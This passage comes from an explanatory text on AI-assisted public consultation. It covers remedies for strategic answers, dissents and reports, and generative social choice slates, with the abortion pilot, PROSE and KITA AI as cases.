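The Habermas Machine experiments don't show how common strategic answers would be in a real consultation. Tessler and colleagues say that the system assumes sincere input and that the likelihood of misrepresentation needs more research. Participants had little reason to lie, because their statements apparently decided nothing. The researchers ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. They also suggest that some participants could learn to manipulate the system through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. Manipulation may therefore be a bigger problem for a panel that meets every month than for a group that meets once. For Ovadya and Thorburn, how well different bridging measures resist manipulation is also an open question.

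A large consultation could measure strategic answering with an experiment. The organizer shows everyone the same drafts and tells a random half that their answers will help choose the winner. The other half are told, truthfully, that the report will include their answers but that these won't affect the choice. If people for patient choice accept D more often when they have no influence over the result, the difference is an estimate of strategic rejection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 75% to 60%, the organizer would need about 150 people from that camp in each half. The drawback is that half the contributors lose their say in which draft wins. A research team could run this test more easily than a government department.

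### Comparing the remedies

The organizer of an ordinary consultation can't wait for that research. Random sampling is the only remedy below with a close counterpart in the Community Notes work. The case for the others rests mainly on reasoning.

| Remedy | Helps most with | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions on accuracy and policy | Refusals that express dislike of the conclusion | People who are willing to lie |
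| Reasons for rejection | Unexplained refusals of an accurate draft | False acceptance |
| Withholding results until the end | Answers aimed at swinging a close contest | People who refuse whatever the odds |
| Random audits | Organized campaigns in large groups | A single false answer in a small group |
| Comparison with original answers | False claims that a draft misstates a view | Opinions slanted from the start |

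Asking about policy separately from accuracy lets people object to what a draft recommends without calling the draft inaccurate. Many people who reject an accurate draft probably just dislike its recommendation and aren't scheming. The separate question also makes a false answer less comfortable, because a contributor who prefers E would have to claim that D misstates her view when she can see on the same page that it doesn't. This makes the form longer, and busy contributors may abandon it. A determined person will still lie, especially if she knows that the policy answer doesn't count.

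The organizer could require anyone who rejects a draft to mark the wrong words or say what is missing. If the contributor who prefers E marks nothing, the organizer can ask her again. If she invents a fault, the writer can revise the draft to address it and see whether she accepts the new version. Someone who finds a new fault after every correction may be stalling, like the debater in Rapoport's scheme who would rather not hear the other side, but she may also be careful. So the organizer should set the number of rounds in advance.

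Requiring reasons only for refusals makes accepting easier than refusing. People who are short of time or write in a second language may accept a draft just to finish the form, which inflates acceptance and hurts the people a summary is most likely to misrepresent. A short reply or a highlighted phrase should be enough to explain a refusal. The organizer can also ask a few randomly chosen people who accepted to explain why, since otherwise nobody examines false acceptance.

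**Withholding information.** The contributor in the example can plan her false rejection only if she knows that D and E are close. Holliday and colleagues' results suggest that limiting what voters know can protect some voting methods well, but not the Borda count. It is better to publish the rule for using the ratings at the start and keep the running totals private until everyone has answered. Contributors then can't see how the process is going, but that is a small loss. Hiding the rule as well would be a mistake in most consultations, because people can't judge or contest a procedure they don't know about, and anyone who finds out will reasonably suspect the organizer of having something to hide.

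**Random audits.** The organizer can briefly interview randomly chosen contributors and ask them to explain their answers. If five people in a large group have answered falsely, interviewing a fifth of all contributors gives about a two-in-three chance of reaching at least one of the five. With only one false answer, the chance is one in five. Interviews take staff time. Some contributors will also feel under suspicion, so the invitation should make clear that the selection is random.

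An open consultation can also use sampling as X does, by comparing the answers of randomly invited people with those of everyone who turned up. A large difference may mean that someone has mobilized supporters, or that people with a strong stake, such as patients, were more likely to volunteer. The organizer should check for the second explanation before discounting anyone. Sampling doesn't help if insincerity is widespread, because if a fifth of a camp lies, about a fifth of a random sample from that camp will lie too.

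One check is to compare what D says about the contributor's camp with what she wrote before seeing any draft. If she wrote that patients should choose because they have a right not to know, and D says exactly that, her claim that it misstates her view is doubtful. But this check brings back an outside judge, who should therefore judge only whether the sentence matches the record. The comparison can't show whether D gives her view enough emphasis or whether she exaggerated her opinion from the beginning. She may also have changed her mind, so the organizer has to ask about that before drawing any conclusion.

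None of these checks can prove that a contributor answered strategically, so suspicious refusals should stay in the count. An organizer who deletes them will eventually delete an honest one, and will also have an easy way to remove inconvenient dissent. The organizer can instead publish the scores with and without the doubtful refusals, so the developer can see whether the choice of draft depends on them. In a camp of four, publishing both scores could reveal who refused, so the report should say only that D and E were one answer apart.

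## What to do when no single summary passes

Sometimes every specific draft fails even though everyone answers honestly. Suppose that after two rounds of revision, the six people who want candour still reject draft D. They accept the sentence about their own view, but they object to the claim that people "have a right not to know", because they think the word "right" settles the argument in advance. The four for patient choice won't accept a version without it. Drafts M and E have failed too, and V passes only because it is vague. The organizer can still publish one of these:

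- a thin common text, which states only what every camp accepts;
- a report of the disagreement, with each camp's size and reasons;
- a summary that most contributors accept, with a dissent from those who reject it;
- a slate, in which each statement speaks for some of the contributors.

### Thin texts, reports and dissents

A thin text can be useful if the organizer admits that it is thin. The ten could publish the fuller version of V, in which they admit that they disagree about whether to give the odds unasked. The developer would know not to let the assistant give falsely hopeful odds, because everyone asked for honesty. But the text leaves out both camps' reasons, so the developer can't tell what a compromise would have to take into account.

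D includes the reasons, and the organizer can publish it even if the six object. The six have authority over the description of their own view, but the word they object to is in the description of the four's view, and the four did write that people have a right not to know. A small change might satisfy the six. D presents the right as a fact, so a reader could think the whole group believes in it. Writing "Four of us say that people have a right not to know" would make clear whose claim it is. If the six still object, the organizer can record in the report that each camp accepts the account of its own view, and that the six object to one word in the account of the other.

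A dissent works as it does in a court with several judges, where the majority's opinion decides the case and a judge who disagrees can publish her reasons beside it. Here, the main text might be M with the numbers added, followed by a passage written by the four. The developer gets a recommendation to act on, and the four can speak in their own words instead of relying on a writer to describe them fairly. However, readers will tend to take the main text as the group's view and the dissent as an exception.

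Everyone in the dissenting camp should answer the own-view question about the dissent, because otherwise one articulate member may speak for the others. The dissent should appear on the same page as the main text, with the number of people who accept it. The organizer should offer a dissent only after contributors have had a chance to correct the main text, since a writer who can fall back on a dissent has less reason to fix an inaccurate draft.

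### How an algorithm writes a slate

A main text with four dissents is nearly a slate already, except that one statement takes precedence. In a slate all the statements have the same standing, so the organizer needs a rule for which views get one. Fish, Gölz and colleagues proposed such a rule in *Generative Social Choice*, which first appeared in 2023. A language model answers two kinds of query:

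- A *generative query* takes a set of people and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. If *r* is 20, the model looks for a statement that some 20 people in the set all rate highly, whatever the others think of it.
- A *discriminative query* takes one person and one statement, and returns how well the statement represents that person. The answer is a predicted endorsement.

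To write *k* statements for *n* people, the algorithm goes through these steps *k* times:

1. It uses the generative query to find the statement that best suits some *n/k* of the remaining people.
2. It uses the discriminative query to pick the *n/k* people whom this statement represents best, and assigns them to it.
3. It sets those people aside.

Suppose 100 people answer the question about survival odds, in the same proportions as the original twenty. Then 45 want the assistant to volunteer the odds, 35 want it to wait for a request, and 20 want it to ask first. A slate of five statements assigns 20 people to each. If everyone prefers their own camp's statements, the algorithm writes two statements for volunteering the odds, one for waiting and one for asking first.

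That leaves 20 people for the fifth statement. Fifteen want the assistant to wait, and five want it to volunteer the odds. The statement now has to satisfy all of them, so the query selects the text whose lowest rating from anyone in the group is highest. The result may be as vague as V. A slate therefore reduces the pressure towards blandness, but some of it can return in the last statement.

### What the guarantee promises

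If the model answers both queries perfectly, the slate has a property that Fish and colleagues call *balanced justified representation*. Write uᵢ(α) for how well statement α represents person *i*, and ω(*i*) for the statement to which the algorithm assigns her. Each statement has *n/k* people, rounded up or down. The guarantee is that there is no group *S*, statement α and rating θ for which all of these hold:

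- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in *S*
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in *S*

With 100 people and five statements, *n/k* is 20, so a group of 20 who agree closely enough is entitled to a statement. If all 20 would say that the same text captures their view "excellently", at least one of them must be assigned a statement she rates that highly.

The proof starts with the first member of such a group whom the algorithm assigns to a statement. When she was assigned, the whole group was still available, so the generative query could have returned the text that all 20 rate "excellently". The statement it did return must therefore have a 20th-highest rating at least as good. She is among the 20 people who rate that statement highest, so she rates it "excellently" or better.

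The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, whereas a minority's protection under the proportional veto depends on which drafts are in the pool. But "at least one of them" is a modest promise. Nineteen people could all rate the same missing statement "exceptionally" and reject the one they got, and the slate would still satisfy the guarantee. A stronger promise, that no group of 20 would all prefer some other statement to their own, is sometimes impossible to keep because preferences can form a cycle.

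The guarantee also depends on how each person rates one statement, not on the sum of her ratings of the whole slate. Suppose we are choosing two statements for two people. Each person has a specific statement that she rates 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate two general statements 2. Adding up the ratings favours the general statements, since they give each person a total of 4 and the specific ones give her 3. Counting one statement per person favours the specific ones, since each person then has a statement she rates 3 instead of 2. Fish and colleagues chose this approach because they expected that adding up ratings would produce slates of vague, inoffensive statements.

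In a large consultation, a generative query can't easily process everyone's answers at once. Fish and colleagues prove that an algorithm that can process the answers of at most an eighth of the people at a time may need exponentially many queries in the worst case. But if people's opinions have limited complexity, random samples are enough, and their size doesn't depend on the number of participants. The sample size in the proof grows with the fourth power of the slate size *k*, so the sample for a slate of ten is at least 16 times as large as for a slate of five.

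### The abortion pilot

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy in August 2024. They recruited 100 people in the United States, chosen to match the country by gender and 2020 presidential vote. The participants wrote about their views, typically for about 26 minutes in total, and rated five example statements. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, handled both queries, but it was poor at finding groups of like-minded people, so the researchers used clustering for that and had the model write the statements.

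To check the predictions, the researchers hid one of each participant's five ratings and had the model predict it. The average error was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. These predictions were much more accurate than those in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, probably because the model had far more information about each person, including their four other ratings. Abortion may also be an unusually easy topic, since people's positions tend to be firm and familiar.

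Three of the five statements in the slate were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original answers, by answering "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

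| | Algorithm's slate | Single-prompt slate |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" (below 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 5.31 | 5.15 |

Of the 100 people, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by their assigned statement. Their average rating for all ten statements was only 2.74, which suggests that the assignment matters a great deal and that people were not simply rating generously.

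The question is close to ideal for the endorsement criterion because it asks about the rater's own view. But a new sample of people rated the slate, not the people who had contributed to it. The researchers also used the new sample's ratings to match each person to a statement, which raises the figures for any slate. A fairer measure of what the algorithm adds is its lead over the single prompt, which had the same advantage. That lead is six people in a hundred, which could be chance.

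Fish and colleagues also looked for groups that might break the guarantee. For each statement from the single-prompt slate, they counted the people who rated it at or above some level and their own statement below that level. The largest such group had five members, all of whom said that a statement in favour of criminalizing abortion in all cases captured their view "exceptionally". It would have needed 20 members to break the guarantee. In the reverse comparison, the largest group had nine. These results are reassuring, but five alternatives are a tiny share of the statements the guarantee is supposed to cover.

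For high-stakes use, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the finished slate alongside statements by other participants. The organizer would adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a neglected group. This is a good idea because it would replace predicted endorsements with real ones.

### Statements of different lengths

In 2025, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia published a successor, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, which replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget. A group can claim a statement if the group's share of the people is at least as large as the statement's share of the words. With 100 people and a budget of 200 words, a group of 20 can claim a statement of up to 40 words.

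Giving each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it deals with the problem of equal space from the first example. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one person who holds the opposite. A slate that gives both opinions the same length would mislead readers, so the nine should get nine tenths of the words. If the original twenty contributors had 100 words, the nine who would volunteer the odds would get 45, the seven who would wait would get 35, and the four who would ask first would get 20, which is enough for a position and a brief reason.

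The successor also drops the assumption that the model answers perfectly. Suppose every predicted rating is within one point of the truth, and the generative query always finds a statement with at least 80% as many supporters as the best one. The guarantee then protects only groups at least 1.25 times as large, so a group needs 25 people instead of 20. They must also rate their own statement more than two points below the rating they all give the alternative. On the pilot's scale, the guarantee rules out a group of 25 who all rate the same missing statement "excellently" and their own less than "well". Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the two points. But the average error in the pilot was 0.93, which means many individual errors must have been larger than one point, so the real guarantee would be weaker still.

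PROSE, the implementation by Boehmer and colleagues, also uses GPT-4o and prompts it for one clear stance instead of a list of views. They found that language models tend to rate short, generic statements highly, so PROSE predicts agreement and specificity separately and deducts up to one point for a lack of detail.

They tested it on three sets of patients' reviews of medicines and on comments from a Polis consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with two single-prompt slates (one written without any of the reviews or comments), a clustering method, and a version of PROSE that wrote five statements of any length. They used a separate GPT-4o prompt to score, from 1 to 6, how well each person's statement represented that person.

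| Data | People | PROSE | Best alternative | Violations, PROSE | Violations, alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 80 | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30–68% |
| Birth control, extreme and middling ratings | 80 | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23–41% |
| Obesity medicine | 80 | 3.39 | 3.20 | 10% | 17–39% |
| Bowling Green | 41 | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13–37% |

The last two columns show how many of 100 sampled statements revealed a group the slate had neglected. The statements were sampled from those PROSE had generated, which probably favours PROSE because it had already considered them.

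PROSE had the highest average score on every dataset, although its lead on the obesity reviews was not statistically significant. On those reviews, the slate written by a model that had read none of them scored 3.15. A score of 3 means a statement captures most of a person's opinion with some omissions or contradictions, so PROSE's scores are decent but not high. The scores are also only predictions, since none of the reviewers or residents saw the slates, and reviews of a pill's side effects are a poor substitute for a dispute about values.

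The first birth-control slate has 14 statements in 160 words. Two are almost the same ("This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and "…subside"), and another is the single word "Disappointing." Each of the 80 people controls only two words, so someone the algorithm can't group with others gets very little space. Fewer, longer statements would be easier to read, but the version with five statements scored lower on all four datasets, even though its slates were two to three times as long.

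### Objections to slates

A slate leaves the developer with the same conflict the contributors had. Someone still has to decide what the assistant does when a user asks about side effects, because five good statements of different views are not an instruction. Low and colleagues wanted a position the group could act on, so they had their platform produce a single statement. In their comparison of ten methods, the statements that language models judged most representative were not the ones most useful to a policymaker.

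The objection that a slate can't replace a decision is correct. But a vague consensus text also leaves the decision to the developer, while making it look as though the contributors had settled it. A slate does lose information about compromise. In the first election among the twenty, Ask won as everyone else's second choice, and a slate with one statement per camp would hide that. The organizer can fix this by asking every contributor which of the other statements they could accept, and publishing those figures too.

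Another problem is that people can accept their own statement without thinking about anyone else's. The 45 people who want the assistant to volunteer the odds might all accept this one:

> The assistant should volunteer survival odds, because people who wait to be asked are lying to the dying.

A statement can represent its own group's view and still insult 35 other people. A prompt that asks for a strong personal opinion may encourage such statements. High ratings for assigned statements, like those in the pilot, don't reveal the insult, because the people insulted are rating a different statement. The organizer should therefore ask everyone the fairness question about the whole slate, including how much space each view gets. It would also help to tell the writer, human or model, to argue for each view without describing other people's motives.

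Small groups are the hardest case. With *k* statements, a group smaller than *n/k* is not guaranteed any of them. In the consultation of twenty, one statement for each of the three camps makes *n/k* 6.7, so the four who would ask first are too few. A slate that includes their view would meet the guarantee, but so would one with two statements for volunteering the odds and one for waiting. With five statements, the threshold falls to four people and they just qualify. But if an organizer keeps increasing *k* to protect small groups, the slate will eventually become so long that nobody reads it.

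A word budget eases the limit but doesn't remove it, because a very small group may get too few words to express its view. Assigning each person to a statement can also make neglected people look represented, because a report that each statement "represents 20 people" counts even those who reject the statement they were assigned. The organizer should report how many of the 20 accept it, and let anyone whom no statement represents add a line of their own.

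### Reporting that people did not converge

A system can also report lasting disagreement as its result. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for policymakers in which several language-model agents debate a policy. Each agent plays an invented stakeholder with a demographic background and an ethical outlook. Agents must give reasons for their proposals and quote any argument they object to. An unanswered objection counts as conceded. A proposal becomes the consensus only if the arguments against it are resolved. Otherwise, the tool reports the remaining positions with the reasons for each, and evaluates them by standards the user chooses, such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

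This format suits a dispute about values. The developer would learn more from a list of the objections each side has and hasn't answered than from D. For example, people who favour candour might reply that a user can always ask the assistant to stop, but have no reply to the point that nobody can forget a number once they have heard it. With real contributors, though, an unanswered objection shouldn't count as conceded, because they may not have seen it or had time to reply.

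Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the output carries the biases of the underlying models and is not a consultation with the population. The stakeholders in the debate are simulated, so there is nobody to endorse or reject the account of their own view. The paper also gives no figures on how closely the simulated disagreements match real ones.

Simulated groups may not agree or disagree as real people would. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of models were given the opinions of real participants and discussed them. On a logic puzzle with a correct answer, the models converged more than people had. On the ethics of using AI in hiring, which 20 people had discussed in a Japanese classroom, the models changed their opinions less than the people did. The second comparison is far too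 small to generalize from, but it suggests that simulations may exaggerate real disagreement. A developer should therefore use them to look for arguments before a consultation, and ask real people whether they agree.

### When to use each option

A thin text is enough when the developer only needs to know which limits everyone accepts and will take responsibility for the rest. It is a bad choice when people disagree about the question the developer asked.

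A dissent works best when the group has to recommend something and most contributors accept the recommendation, but one or two camps do not. If the camps are nearly equal, a report of the disagreement is fairer, because with a dissent a few votes would decide which view becomes the main text.

A report is the best default for a small consultation. It needs no algorithm or predictions, and each camp can check the sentence about itself. It becomes hard to write when there are many camps, or when people disagree about so many things that they don't fall into camps.

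A slate of statements is most useful when no single summary passes, especially if hundreds of people have written long answers and nobody knows in advance how their views divide. If the camps differ a lot in size, it is better to limit the slate's total word count than to fix the number of statements. The organizer also needs enough time to have the contributors rate the finished slate, because until they do, the claim that it represents them is only a prediction.
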